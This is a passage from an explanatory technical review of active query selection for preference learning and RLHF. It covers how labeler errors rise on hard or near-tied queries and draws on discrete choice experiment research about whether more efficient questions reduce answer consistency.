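P(B) is the first formula with A and B swapped, and setting δ to zero restores the usual two-answer formula. With δ at 1, the value they used, a person who values both options equally answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If the options differ in value by 3, the person answers "About Equal" 10% of the time and picks the worse option about 2% of the time, down from 5% without the third answer. Two identical options no longer get the top score under volume removal, because the three answers aren't equally likely. Wrong answers fell under both methods, for example from 2.8 to 1.1 for information gain on the abstract system. Information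 gain still learned faster than volume removal.

A query can also take more effort than its answer is worth. The researchers subtract a penalty from the information gain, which may stand for the labeler's time or for how hard the query is to interpret, and the learner stops when even the best remaining query has a negative total. They prove that a list of further queries is worth no more than the same number of copies of the best current one, so if that query's total is negative, the list's is too. The proof covers only lists fixed in advance, and an early answer might reveal a much better query to ask next. The 2019 paper also claimed that picking the best query one at a time is provably close to the best overall plan. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper that incorporates the 2019 work, drops that claim for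 a similar reason, stating that information gain offers no such guarantee when the learner adapts to the answers.

In one test, the cost was lower for pairs that differed mainly in a single feature, on the grounds that people can interpret them more easily. This steers the learner away from pairs that involve trade-offs between features. In theory the learner gives up some information, in exchange for answers that may be more reliable in practice. But the test used only simulated users, who don't find trade-offs confusing.

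The studies with real people were small, with 15 people watching the driving and tossing simulations and 12 watching the physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage them to be consistent. Each person then answered 30 queries per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each query, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice had been and said whether they could tell the options apart.

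People rated the information gain queries as significantly easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart. Information gain largely avoided such pairs, and the difference was significant for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, each person watched two movements, one optimized for the weights learned from their answers to the information gain queries and the other for the weights learned from their answers to the volume removal queries. On average, they significantly preferred the one from information gain.

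That last result is the most useful one here because it tests whether the learner found out what people wanted, but it doesn't show that people made fewer errors. The researchers didn't repeat queries or ask people to reconsider their answers, so the easier queries may have led to better behavior either because people answered them more accurately or because each correct answer revealed more. The comparison method can also give its top score to two identical options, and random query selection would have been a harder test.

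Easy queries may also have a drawback. Bıyık et al. (2021), the published version of the longer paper, mention later research suggesting that such questions can make people think the robot hasn't learned something when it has. If labelers believe the robot is ignoring their answers, they may put less effort into later ones, although the paper doesn't report that they do.

### When the labeler model is wrong

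The learner calculates labeler uncertainty from the assumed formula instead of observing it, and Bıyık and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of their method. One possible mistake is to overestimate how reliable labelers are overall. The most informative gap is 2.4 / β, where β is the reliability coefficient in the formula. If the true β is 0.5, the learner should pick pairs with a gap of about 4.8. If it assumes a β of 1, it instead picks pairs with a gap of 2.4, which are harder than they should be. It also gives the answers too much weight, because it predicts that labelers will choose the better output 92% of the time when they actually do so 77% of the time.

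The formula also leaves out the effort of reading and checking. Suppose two long proofs differ by 5 units of reward because one contains a hidden error. The formula predicts that labelers will pick the correct proof 99% of the time, but labelers who can't find the error may do little better than chance, or may all pick the proof that is written more confidently. Selecting queries by information gain would then favor this one because the learner wrongly treats it as easy.

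One participant in a study of the Fetch robot found it "tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were [asking]" and wanted the display to show which movement avoided a collision better. The queries came from volume removal, and Bıyık and colleagues took the remark as evidence that this method can produce very difficult queries. But the participant was complaining that the relevant difference was hard to see, and choosing queries by information gain can't fix that unless the model of the labeler includes what people can see.

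This makes the theory less reassuring. Choosing queries by information gain protects against close pairs, where the survey evidence that people take shortcuts is weak, but not against queries that are hard to understand, where that evidence is strongest.

### When the easy questions run out

Even with a perfect model of the labeler, the learner eventually has to ask hard questions. Suppose the robot has narrowed the user's ideal speed to between 5.5 and 6 meters per second. To narrow it further, it needs two speeds with a midpoint inside that range, such as 1.5 and 10. A user whose ideal is 5.5 is 4 away from the slow option and 4.5 away from the fast one. Because these distances differ by 0.5, the user picks the slow option only 62% of the time. Users whose ideals are nearer the midpoint are even less predictable.

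The robot can't make the question easier by moving the speeds further apart, because both then move away from the preferred speed by the same amount. Choosing between 1.5 and 10 meters per second is hard even though the speeds are easy to tell apart, because one is much too slow, the other is much too fast, and they are almost equally bad. The answer provides about 0.015 bits, roughly a fiftieth of what the robot learned by asking about 2.5 and 7.5 at the start. As the learner improves, the pairs whose answers it still can't predict are increasingly ones that the labeler also finds close. This fits the simulations, where choosing queries by information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early queries.

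How soon this happens depends on how much there is to learn. The robot in the example has to learn one number, while a chatbot's reward model has to score responses to a wide variety of requests. The model may predict preferences well for recipes and poorly for legal advice, so the developer can skip the close pairs about recipes and ask easy questions about law. A developer with a limited budget may never run out of such questions. In that case, near-ties will make up most of the queries only if the selection rule can't distinguish pairs on a topic the model hasn't learned from pairs it correctly scores as close.

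### Methods that look for near-ties

Several recent methods for language models don't make this distinction well. The simplest, entropy sampling, selects the pairs for which the reward model's predicted probability is closest to 50%. A prediction of 50% may mean that the model hasn't learned which response people prefer, or that it has learned that people are split. Information gain separates these cases by comparing the predictions of many candidate models, which takes a lot of computation with large networks. Entropy sampling treats the two cases alike and so repeats the basic mistake of volume removal.

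*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses a threshold instead. Its method collects a label when the predicted gap is less than 1.5, which means the model gives the likelier answer a probability below 82%. Otherwise the model trains on its own prediction as if a labeler had confirmed it. On a dataset of about 62,000 pairs, the method used about 32,000 labels, all for the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps. If labelers are less reliable on close pairs, there are no labels on easy pairs to dilute their errors. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem as it would occur in practice, because the labels came from an existing dataset and nobody had to answer a long run of close pairs.

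Their theoretical analysis covers a different rule, which asks for a label when the two responses differ in ways the learner has seldom seen before. That rule can skip a near-tie if the responses differ in familiar ways. They replaced this measure of unfamiliarity with the predicted gap because it doesn't carry over directly to large networks, and they acknowledge that their theoretical results don't apply to the practical version. The theory also assumes that the best response beats every worse one by at least some minimum amount. The guaranteed limit on the number of labels grows with the inverse square of that minimum, so halving the minimum quadruples the limit.

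*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* deliberately looks for near-ties because it aims to predict the preferred response in every pair, and confusing two nearly equal responses counts as much as confusing a good one with a terrible one. Zhao and Jun calculate a range of plausible values for the gap between the responses in each pair. If the whole range lies above or below zero, the preferred response is already clear and the learner can ignore the pair. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair whose range would have to shrink the most to exclude zero, measured as the width of the uncertainty minus the size of the estimated gap. A second algorithm works in rounds. It sets aside pairs with an estimated gap above 1 in the first round, above 0.5 in the second and above 0.25 in the third, so it concentrates on closer and closer pairs, though it may settle them partly by asking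 about other pairs with related features.

The closest pairs need many answers. With a gap of 0.1, a simple majority vote would need about 1,100 answers to have a 95% chance of getting the order right. This figure assumes, as the paper does, that labelers follow the formula exactly. If a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, moved 3 of every 100 answers from the better response to the worse one, the better response would win 49.5% of the time instead of 52.5%. Collecting more answers would then make the learner more confident in the wrong order. A method that concentrates on near-ties is therefore vulnerable to even a small bias that labelers share.

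Other methods don't specifically select near-ties. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) choose the prompt and two responses whose differences the learner is most uncertain about, given its earlier queries. They don't directly use the predicted gap for the new pair. They too assume that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so their method cannot avoid a pair that is unlike earlier queries but very hard to judge. The rule that Shen and colleagues recommend falls between this approach and entropy sampling because it considers both how much the responses differ and how close the prediction is to 50%. They tested eight rules on two datasets but used existing reward models in place of labelers, so the tests did not include errors from fatigue or from skipping the end of a long response.

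Published accounts sometimes disagree about which queries a method selects. In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues proposed an influential rule based on how certain the model is of its preference. *CoAct* (2026) says the rule picks the pairs with the lowest certainty, while Shen and colleagues say it picks those with the largest predicted difference. These opposite rules would give labelers very different work. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a related two-step rule that uses first the language model's uncertainty and then the gap in reward, with the same number of labels for each.

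*ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces two methods for selecting pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. If the predictions are right, these pairs are easy for a labeler to judge, but their information gain may be low because the model is already fairly sure of the answers. The researchers choose them because earlier results suggest that clear contrasts between good and bad responses are useful for fine-tuning a language model. Near-ties may therefore be of little use to a developer who wants better responses, but a developer who wants a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can't avoid them.

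## What is a query worth when errors rise with difficulty?

A learner can be completely unsure of an answer and still learn almost nothing from it if the labeler is often wrong. Suppose the learner considers two outputs equally likely to be the better one. An answer that is right 95% of the time then provides 0.71 bits of information about which is better, while one that is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03. An easy query can provide more than the 60% answer does, even if the learner can nearly predict the result. When the labeler is right 95% of the time, the answer provides 0.17 bits if the learner is already 95% sure which output is better, and about 0.04 if it is 99% sure.

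These figures come from the same subtraction as information gain. If a learner is 95% sure which output is better and the labeler is right 95% of the time, the learner expects the answer to favor the likelier output 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). That prediction has an entropy of 0.453 bits. The labeler's own errors account for 0.286 of those, leaving 0.167 bits of information. Labelers would have to answer the 50-50 query correctly about 74% of the time for it to provide as much. The value of an unpredictable query therefore depends on how fast accuracy falls as queries get harder.

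### Three models of labeler error

In the simplest model, the labeler gives the wrong answer at a constant rate, say on 10% of queries, whatever the outputs are. This fits a slip of the finger. The second model is the logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry formula, where the error rate depends only on the gap in value. A third model adds shortcuts:

P(A) = (1 − s(d)) × sigmoid(βΔ) + s(d) × c

Here Δ is the value of A minus the value of B, and β is how sharply the labeler responds to that gap. The labeler takes a shortcut with probability s(d), which rises with the query's difficulty d, for instance how much there is to read or check. A labeler who takes a shortcut picks A with probability c. If they click at random, c is 0.5. If they always pick the longer output, c is 1 when A is longer and 0 when B is.

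The first two models are special cases of the third. Setting s to zero gives logistic noise. The third model gives constant flips when s is constant, c is 0.5, and β is so large that the labeler always picks the better output unless they take a shortcut. If such a labeler clicks at random on 20% of queries, they get 10% of all queries wrong, whatever the size of the gap, because half of their random clicks are wrong.

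The models differ most when a query is hard to check. The table shows how often a labeler picks the better output if β is 1 and the labeler takes shortcuts on half of the hard-to-check queries and no others.

| Query | Constant flips (10%) | Logistic noise | Random shortcuts | Shortcuts that favor the worse output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 3, easy to check | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Gap of 3, hard to check | 90% | 95% | 73% | 48% |
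| Gap of 0.1, easy to check | 90% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Gap of 0.1, hard to check | 90% | 52% | 51% | 26% |

Random shortcuts matter a great deal when one output is much better but the labeler has to work to see it, and hardly at all for the close pairs, since the labeler was nearly guessing on those anyway.

Machine learning researchers call errors like these instance-dependent label noise, meaning the chance of a wrong label varies from item to item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this noise as typical of preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Most methods for learning from noisy labels don't account for this variation.

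### How an average hides the hard queries

Suppose 80% of the pairs in a pool are easy and 20% are hard, and labelers answer 90% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones correctly. If the developer draws pairs at random, 84% of the answers are correct. If a selection rule fills 80% of the queries with hard pairs, only 66% of the answers are correct. Accuracy drops because the labelers see more hard pairs, even though they are as careful as before.

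A developer could easily miss this. Labelers would score 90% on test items with obvious answers both before and after the change, and 84% in a trial on random pairs. Giving some of the selected queries to a second labeler would work better, as long as the two labelers make errors independently. They would agree on 82% of easy pairs and 52% of hard ones, so agreement would fall from 76% in a random sample to 58% in the selected one.

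The selection rule could still be worth using, but only late in training. With these accuracy rates, an easy pair becomes less informative than a 50-50 hard pair once the learner is about 99% sure of the easy one.

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested how much such errors matter for ordinary classification. The experiments used three public datasets, on breast tumors, banknotes and telescope signals. A simple classifier started with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more, either at random or by uncertainty sampling, which picks the items closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Uy added labeling errors at average rates of 2.5% to 30%. In one condition every item had the same chance of a wrong label, and in another the chance was higher for items that were difficult for a separate model.

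With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy averaged over the course of labeling. At six of the eight error rates on the tumor data, difficulty-dependent errors cut this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than constant errors did. The other two datasets showed no clear difference between the two kinds of error. Uncertainty sampling still beat random selection on average in every condition, which is better than the calculation above might suggest.

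Uncertainty sampling might suffer because it collects more wrong labels, or because a wrong label near the boundary does more damage. To separate these explanations, Uy ran a control with about the same number of wrong labels, placed at random. Errors on hard items did no detectable extra harm compared with random errors, and on the telescope data, at two error rates, they did less harm, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. Uy advises developers to measure the error rate among the labels they acquire as well as in the whole pool.

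These results apply only to random errors. Uy capped the chance of a wrong label at 45%, so the correct label was always more likely. When labelers rely on the same shortcut cue, the wrong label can be more likely.

### Random guesses and shared cues

If five labelers independently answer a hard query and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 labelers, this rises to 85%. Now suppose that every labeler picks the longer output, which is better in 60% of pairs. Each labeler is still right 60% of the time, but adding more labelers doesn't make the majority more accurate, because they all vote for the wrong output in the other 40% of pairs.

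Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that when labels contain random errors, the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the correct ones, provided the error rate stays below 50% for every item and doesn't depend on which label is correct. The rate may differ from item to item. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a learner can find this classifier, but the noise makes it harder. If the highest error rate is ρ, a classifier's shortfall from the best possible accuracy can be up to 1 / (1 − 2ρ) times as large on the correct labels as on the noisy ones, or five times as large when ρ is 40%.

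A moderate number of random errors may do limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random noise in 25% of the labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for such models, from 84.3% to 80.4%.

Menon and colleagues' guarantee covers which output is better, but a reward model also has to learn how much better. In the table, random shortcuts reduce the share of labelers who pick the better of two hard-to-check outputs from 95% to 73%. A reward model that assumes logistic noise converts 73% to a reward gap of about 1, when the true gap is 3, so it learns to penalize hidden errors too lightly. Because these pairs then look closer than they are, a rule that selects near-ties is also more likely to choose them.

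Cue-driven errors don't satisfy the conditions of the proof, because the cue makes one wrong answer more likely than the other. Suppose labelers compare equally good outputs and judge by length alone half of the time. The longer output wins 75% of these comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.1 points higher even though it is no better. Collecting more answers only makes the estimate of this bonus more precise. Because the same model scores all outputs, it may also apply the bonus to outputs that labelers would have judged carefully.

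A shared cue that favors the worse output reverses the majority most easily on near-ties. When the gap is 0.1, labelers need to follow the cue on only about 5% of queries to reverse the majority, compared with about 48% when the gap is 3.

### When the learner assumes the wrong errors

In the earlier example of two long proofs, one has a hidden error that lowers its value by 5 units. A learner that assumes logistic noise and treats either proof as equally likely to be flawed predicts that labelers will pick the sound one 99.3% of the time and that an answer will provide 0.94 bits. If labelers are actually right 60% of the time, the answer provides 0.03 bits, so the learner has overestimated its value about thirtyfold.

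The learner also gives the answer too much weight. After one answer, it assigns a 99.3% probability that the chosen proof is better, when it should assign 60%. In 40 of every 100 such cases the chosen proof is the worse one, and the learner's estimate gives it no reason to ask again. If it does ask again and gets the opposite answer, its estimate returns to 50%, and it values the query as highly as it did at the start.

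The same problem occurs in adaptive experiments, which choose each question based on earlier answers. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that getting the response model wrong predicts biased conclusions, and that models that allow for noisier responses reduce the bias. For preference queries, this would mean assuming a lower β, which would make the learner less confident after each answer. But it wouldn't steer the learner away from the proofs, because a lower β leads it to choose queries with even larger gaps. To avoid the proofs, the learner needs an estimate of s(d), or at least some measure of how hard a query is to check.

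### Tests with simulated teachers

Researchers usually test selection rules on simulated teachers, which are programs that use a known reward function to answer queries. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues consider this useful for comparing methods but insufficient, because it can miss fatigue, distraction and disagreement between labelers. They also discuss satisficing, and knew of no study that had measured such response biases in RLHF.

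The best-known set of teachers comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark in which simulated robots learn tasks such as walking or pressing a button. Each query shows two short clips of behavior. One teacher always picks the clip with the higher reward, and each of the others changes one thing:

- "Stoc" follows the logistic formula.
- "Mistake" flips 10% of its answers.
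- "Equal" declares a tie when the rewards are close.
- "Skip" rejects a query when both clips are poor.
- "Myopic" gives more weight to the end of each clip.

Learners often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two teachers that gave wrong answers at random. In tests of selection rules on a four-legged robot, the rules based on model uncertainty did best, even with the Equal teacher, where they produced more ties than the other rules. This favors active selection, but the Equal teacher recognizes every close pair and reports it as a tie, whereas a labeler who satisfices would pick one of the clips.

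The Myopic teacher comes closest to using a shortcut, since someone who remembers only the end of a clip may judge by it, but its bias is the same on easy and hard queries. None of these teachers becomes more likely to use a cue as checking gets harder. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this design, combining five of B-Pref's imperfections, and its teacher has no difficulty-dependent shortcut either.

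In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) built a simulated teacher that does guess more on hard queries. It answers at random when the total rewards of the two behaviors differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average. In the formula, s is 1 for these close pairs and 0 for all others, and c is 0.5. They used this teacher to examine disagreement sampling, which trains several reward models and picks the queries on which their predictions vary most. With the threshold at 30% of the average, only 24% to 36% of the selected queries, depending on the task, had a large enough reward difference to avoid a random answer. Since half of the random answers were right, about 62% to 68% of all the labels would have been correct.

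They didn't give the corresponding share for randomly chosen queries, so it is hard to know how much of this the selection rule caused. They do give a theoretical reason to think the rule contributed. The sigmoid curve is steepest in the middle, so the same spread in the models' scores produces more disagreement about a close pair than about a distant one. But this argument assumes the spread is equal for all behaviors, and reward models should disagree more about unfamiliar ones. The rule is useful to the extent that it finds those unfamiliar behaviors.

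A little evidence from people comes from *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which the researchers themselves compared clips of a simulated walker. Their answers matched the benchmark's reward function 67% of the time when disagreement sampling picked the queries, and 87% of the time when a rule designed to find clearer pairs picked them. They answered about 300 queries for each rule, and some mismatches may reflect a different idea of good walking. Still, 67% is low for people who knew the task and could skip unclear queries.

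Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a larger comparison. A simulated walker learned to stand, walk and run from either a perfect simulated teacher or the majority vote of 50 people per query. Both versions used disagreement sampling. They did about equally well until the last round of queries. After that, the human-trained walkers reached 61% of the ideal score for standing, compared with 96% for the teacher-trained walkers. The differences were smaller for walking (80% and 91%) and running (53% and 60%).

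The researchers conclude that people give worse guidance once the behaviors come close to the target. But agreement among the 50 people rose over the same period, from poor to moderate on a standard scale, which wouldn't happen if more of them were guessing. They may have shared a cue or applied a different standard from the benchmark's. One walker that learned to "walk" from human answers was running, with both feet off the ground. The simulated teacher also had an unfair advantage, because it answered from the reward function the researchers used to score the results.

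### When a wrong answer costs little

A wrong answer about two nearly equal outputs barely changes the ranking. If a developer keeps whichever output the labeler picks, the average loss is the error rate multiplied by the gap between the outputs. Under logistic noise, this loss is about 0.05 units for a gap of 0.1 and 0.14 for a gap of 3, even though labelers are wrong nine or ten times as often on the closer pair. If the pair with the larger gap is hard to check, random shortcuts raise its loss to 0.82, and a cue that favors the worse output raises it to 1.57.

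In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used a small AI model as the teacher in CartPole, a task in which a learner balances a pole on a moving cart. The teacher compared images of the pole and got 46% of the answers wrong, but the learner still scored −201. Another learner received the same share of errors spread evenly over all queries. It scored −2,237 and failed completely. Most of the AI teacher's mistakes involved images that looked alike, so it still gave useful answers when the pole was clearly upright in one image and falling in the other.

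Human labels can also be good training data even when they don't closely match the reward function. In the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote agreed with the simulated teacher on only 58% to 75% of queries, but the walkers trained on human labels did slightly better on all three tasks than those trained on the simulated teacher's labels. The researchers attribute this to people marking ties, which the simulated teacher never did.

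Errors on close pairs can do more harm when the pairs are close only by the learner's estimate. In another experiment, Li and colleagues put all the errors on the pairs with the smallest gaps according to the reward model being trained. With errors on 30% of the labels, a simulated cheetah learning to run had an average final score of 182, compared with 473 when the same number of errors were placed at random. An undertrained reward model may predict a small gap between two behaviors of very different value, and a wrong answer then prevents it from learning the difference. The experiment is harsher than random guessing, though, because every answer on the affected pairs was wrong. The effect also varied by task. For a walking robot, errors placed this way did less harm than random errors at rates up to 30%.

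Images that look alike can still differ in value. Li and colleagues also tried AI teachers on a task in which a robot arm moves a soccer ball into a goal. The teachers again made most of their mistakes on images that looked alike, but this time no learner solved the task. In some images the goal almost hid the ball, so the teacher could easily miss the one detail that determined which image was better.

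## What have choice experiments found when questions are made more informative?

For decades, economists and market researchers have run discrete choice experiments, in which people answer questions much like preference queries. The researcher describes each option with a short list of features, such as price and travel time, and people choose between the options. Researchers then fit a logit model to estimate how much weight people give each feature. With two options, this model is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score r written as a weighted sum of the features. Researchers in this field have also compared how real people answer more and less informative questions.

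*Experimental Design Influences on Stated Choice Outputs* (Bliemer, Rose and Beelaerts van Blokland) asked 618 members of a Dutch survey panel to choose between flights from Amsterdam to Barcelona. In the model fitted to their choices, each extra euro lowered a ticket's score by 0.028, and each extra minute of transfer time lowered it by 0.015. Suppose a nonstop ticket costs €100, a ticket with a two-hour transfer costs €50, and they are otherwise the same. The nonstop ticket then scores 0.4 higher (120 × 0.015 − 50 × 0.028), so the model predicts that 60% of people choose it. If the price difference rises to about €64, the two tickets score the same.

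### The case for balanced options

Researchers traditionally planned their questions as if every feature had a weight of zero. Under that assumption, people choose at random, and the only way to learn more from an answer is to make the options differ more. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, started from rough advance estimates of the weights and rearranged the features until the options in each question were closer in value. Applying this principle, called utility balance, to five existing sets of questions reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the advance estimates were badly wrong. The calculation assumes that people answer balanced questions as carefully as unbalanced ones.

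Making every question perfectly balanced would be a mistake. If every question set the price difference at €64, people would split evenly whether they cared a great deal about both money and time or hardly at all. The researcher would learn the exchange rate between the two but not how strongly either one affects choices. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (Kanninen, 2002) derived the most efficient designs mathematically. They resemble standard ones, except that the researcher uses one feature to set how likely people are to choose each option.

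Price is a natural candidate for this role. If it can take any value and the other features each vary between two levels, the best gap u between two options satisfies

u × tanh(u/2) = 2 / K

where K is the number of weights to estimate. With one weight, this is the earlier formula that gave a 92% chance of picking the preferred output. Each additional weight brings the best question closer to a coin toss:

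| Weights to estimate | Best gap in score | Chance of picking the preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 67% |

For the two tickets, K is 2. The researcher should price the nonstop flight about €9 higher in half of the questions and about €119 higher in the other half. Most people then have a clear preference each time, and the two price differences lie on either side of €64, the difference at which the tickets are equally attractive.

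A chatbot's reward model has many more than eight weights to learn, so the 92% figure understates how hard its most informative queries are. As K rises, the most informative questions involve trade-offs between many features at once, with options of nearly equal value. These are hard for people to judge, and Huber and Zwerina's savings depend on how well people cope with them.

Efficient designs are now common. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review, found that 13 of the 25 choice experiments that reported their design method used an efficient design.

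### Do people answer efficient questions less consistently?

*Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) found that people chose less consistently as questions became more statistically efficient, however many features the options had. The study ran 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of features and how much the options differed on them. Some researchers had expected efficient questions to get better answers, because a near-tie might interest people more than an obvious choice, or make them take longer and so choose more carefully.

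The researchers found that the error itself grew, which corresponds to a lower β. This is in addition to the drop in predictability that the logit model already predicts when options are close in value. The relationship remained statistically significant after Louviere and colleagues allowed for differences in people's tastes, which can look like inconsistency when a model pools their answers.

Efficient questions can still reduce the number of respondents needed, even if they make answers less consistent. Near balance, the number of answers needed for a given relative precision is proportional to 1/β². A fall in β of about 5% therefore cancels a 10% reduction in respondents, while cancelling a 50% reduction takes a fall of about 29%. Louviere and colleagues established that consistency falls, but a researcher also needs to know whether it falls enough to cancel the reduction.

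An earlier experiment by Viney, Savage and Louviere tested utility balance more directly. *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) reports that it compared a balanced design with a random one and an orthogonal one, in which features vary independently of each other. The balanced design produced more random variation in the answers, but the estimated weights didn't differ. We would expect this if people tried equally hard but made more mistakes, not if they switched to a shortcut that favored one feature.

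The flight study detected no difference in the amount of error among its three designs, one orthogonal and two efficient. Bliemer and colleagues assigned about 200 people to each design, and everyone answered six questions with five tickets each. For seven of the nine features compared, establishing that the feature mattered took 16% to 61% more respondents with the orthogonal design than with the better efficient design. For the other two, price and transfer time, a handful of people was enough under any design.

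Bliemer and colleagues argue that their result doesn't contradict the 44 experiments, because their study kept the number of features and options constant. This can only partly explain the difference, since Louviere and colleagues found the same relationship whatever the number of features. The website may also have helped by letting people sort the tickets by price or travel time and display total prices, which made the comparisons less work.

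But the designs produced different estimates of what travelers wanted. Dividing the weight on transfer time by the weight on ticket price gives the value of a shorter transfer. An hour was worth about €19 in the orthogonal design, €39 in one efficient design and €51 in the other. Bliemer and colleagues point out that the orthogonal design included some questions with an obviously best ticket. People rarely get these wrong, which can inflate the estimated weights. Inflation could explain why the orthogonal design gave a larger weight on price, but not why it gave a smaller weight on transfer time, so it can't fully account for the different estimates.

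Olsen and Meyerhoff (2017), in *Will the alphabet soup of design criteria affect discrete choice experiment results?*, found something similar when they compared four designs in a ground beef study. All four performed well statistically, but estimates of what people would pay differed significantly between designs in several cases, even with many observations. A developer who checks only how much error a selection rule produces could miss this kind of change.

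Ordinary questions also produce a lot of error. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published political science studies, which typically set the options' features at random. They ran thirteen surveys with 9,472 respondents in total. When people saw the same pair twice within moments, they made the same choice only about 75% of the time. If every answer had the same independent chance of differing from the person's real preference, this rate would imply a chance of about 15%. That estimate leaves out errors from consistent habits, such as always picking the cheapest option.

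### When people choose by a single feature

A survey about end-of-life care tested for this behavior by giving the same 525 people two sets of questions. Each question offered two care plans that differed on up to seven features, including cost. The first set had eight questions with the highest possible statistical efficiency and used only the top and bottom levels of each feature, so people had to weigh large advantages against large disadvantages. The second set had four questions from a less efficient design that also used intermediate levels, which reduced the need to trade off every feature at once.

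In the efficient set, 60% of people based all eight answers on a single feature, and most of them always chose the cheapest plan. A third of that 60%, or 20% of the whole sample, broke their rule at least once in the easier set.

Random answering can't produce the first result. Eight choices between two plans can be answered in 256 ways, and only 14 of those follow one feature in the same direction every time (seven features, two directions each). So about 5% of people who clicked at random would appear to use a single feature.

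Occasional slips don't fully explain the second result either. Suppose everyone followed a single-feature rule in both sets and slipped at the same constant rate. That rate would have to be about 6% for 60% of people to answer eight questions without a slip. About 23% of those people would then slip at least once in the next four questions, which is well short of a third. The expected share would be even lower if some people were more careless than others, because the careless ones would already have slipped in the first set. More people traded features off in the easier set than a constant error rate can explain, which suggests that some of them changed their decision rule.

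Respondents may also have used the same decision rule in both sets but faced different trade-offs. For example, someone might value the full range of costs at 4 units and each of the other six features at 0.5. In the efficient set, this person always chooses the cheaper plan, because the other features add up to at most 3 units. In the easier set, the costs may differ by only a third of the range, worth about 1.3 units, which the other features can outweigh. This person considers all seven features in both sets but appears to use only cost in the efficient set.

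The order of the sets could also matter. If the easier set came second, people might have grown bored with their rule, become familiar enough with the other features to use them, or started to make more mistakes. A stronger test would randomize the order and keep the same range of costs in both sets. It would also help to ask people how they decided.

The study is therefore good evidence that many people answered by a rule, but weaker evidence that efficiency caused this. Two-thirds of those who chose by a single feature followed the same rule in the easier set, as people who really care most about cost would. Efficiency also does not always increase reliance on price, since the air travelers gave price more weight relative to transfer time in the less efficient design.

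If the rule was a shortcut, it would bias the results badly by leading the researchers to conclude that most people care about little except the cost of their care. Estimated weights were also smaller in the efficient set, which the researchers took as a sign of either weaker preferences or less consistent choices.

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for similar behavior in choices about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizzas, using 32 or 33 designs for each. They checked whether any fixed set of weights could predict all of a person's choices. Random answers can easily pass this test when the questionnaire is short. In their simplest example, with four questions, half of all possible answer sequences pass. So they simulated how often random answers would pass under each design and allowed for that in the analysis.

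People were still more likely to be perfectly predictable when the options differed on more features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that satisficing may make choices look more deterministic. But large differences can also make it easier for a careful person to choose consistently, and their measure doesn't distinguish satisficing from careful choice.

These results seem to conflict with the 44 experiments, where efficient questions made people less consistent. Both findings could be right if people respond to difficult trade-offs in different ways. Some may follow a rule, which makes their answers easy to predict, while others try to weigh everything and make more mistakes.

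### A bias that arises without shortcuts

Choosing close pairs can distort the results even when people answer as carefully as they can. In adaptive conjoint analysis, a widely used market research method, software shows a person two products and asks them to rate how much they prefer one to the other. It then picks the next pair to be as close in value as possible, based on its estimates so far. Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that choosing pairs this way makes features look more valuable than they are, and that it inflates the value of minor features by a larger proportion.

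Suppose a handle on a laptop bag is worth 20 to someone and a better color is worth 30. The software first asks them to compare the two. The color is worth 10 more to them, but ratings are imprecise, so suppose their answer is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low.

If their rating is too high, it puts the color 30 above the handle. The software then estimates that the handle is worth less than the color, so a bag with a handle and one without should be the closer pair in value, and the next question compares them. On average, the answer gives the correct value of 20 for the handle, and the software adds 30 to get 50 for the color. If their rating is too low, it puts the handle 10 above the color. The next question is then about the color, the answer gives its value as 30, and the software adds 10 to get 40 for the handle.

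Averaged over the two cases, the estimate is 30 for the handle and 40 for the color. Both are 10 too high, which overstates the handle's value by half and the color's by a third. The errors don't cancel out because the first error determines which question comes next.

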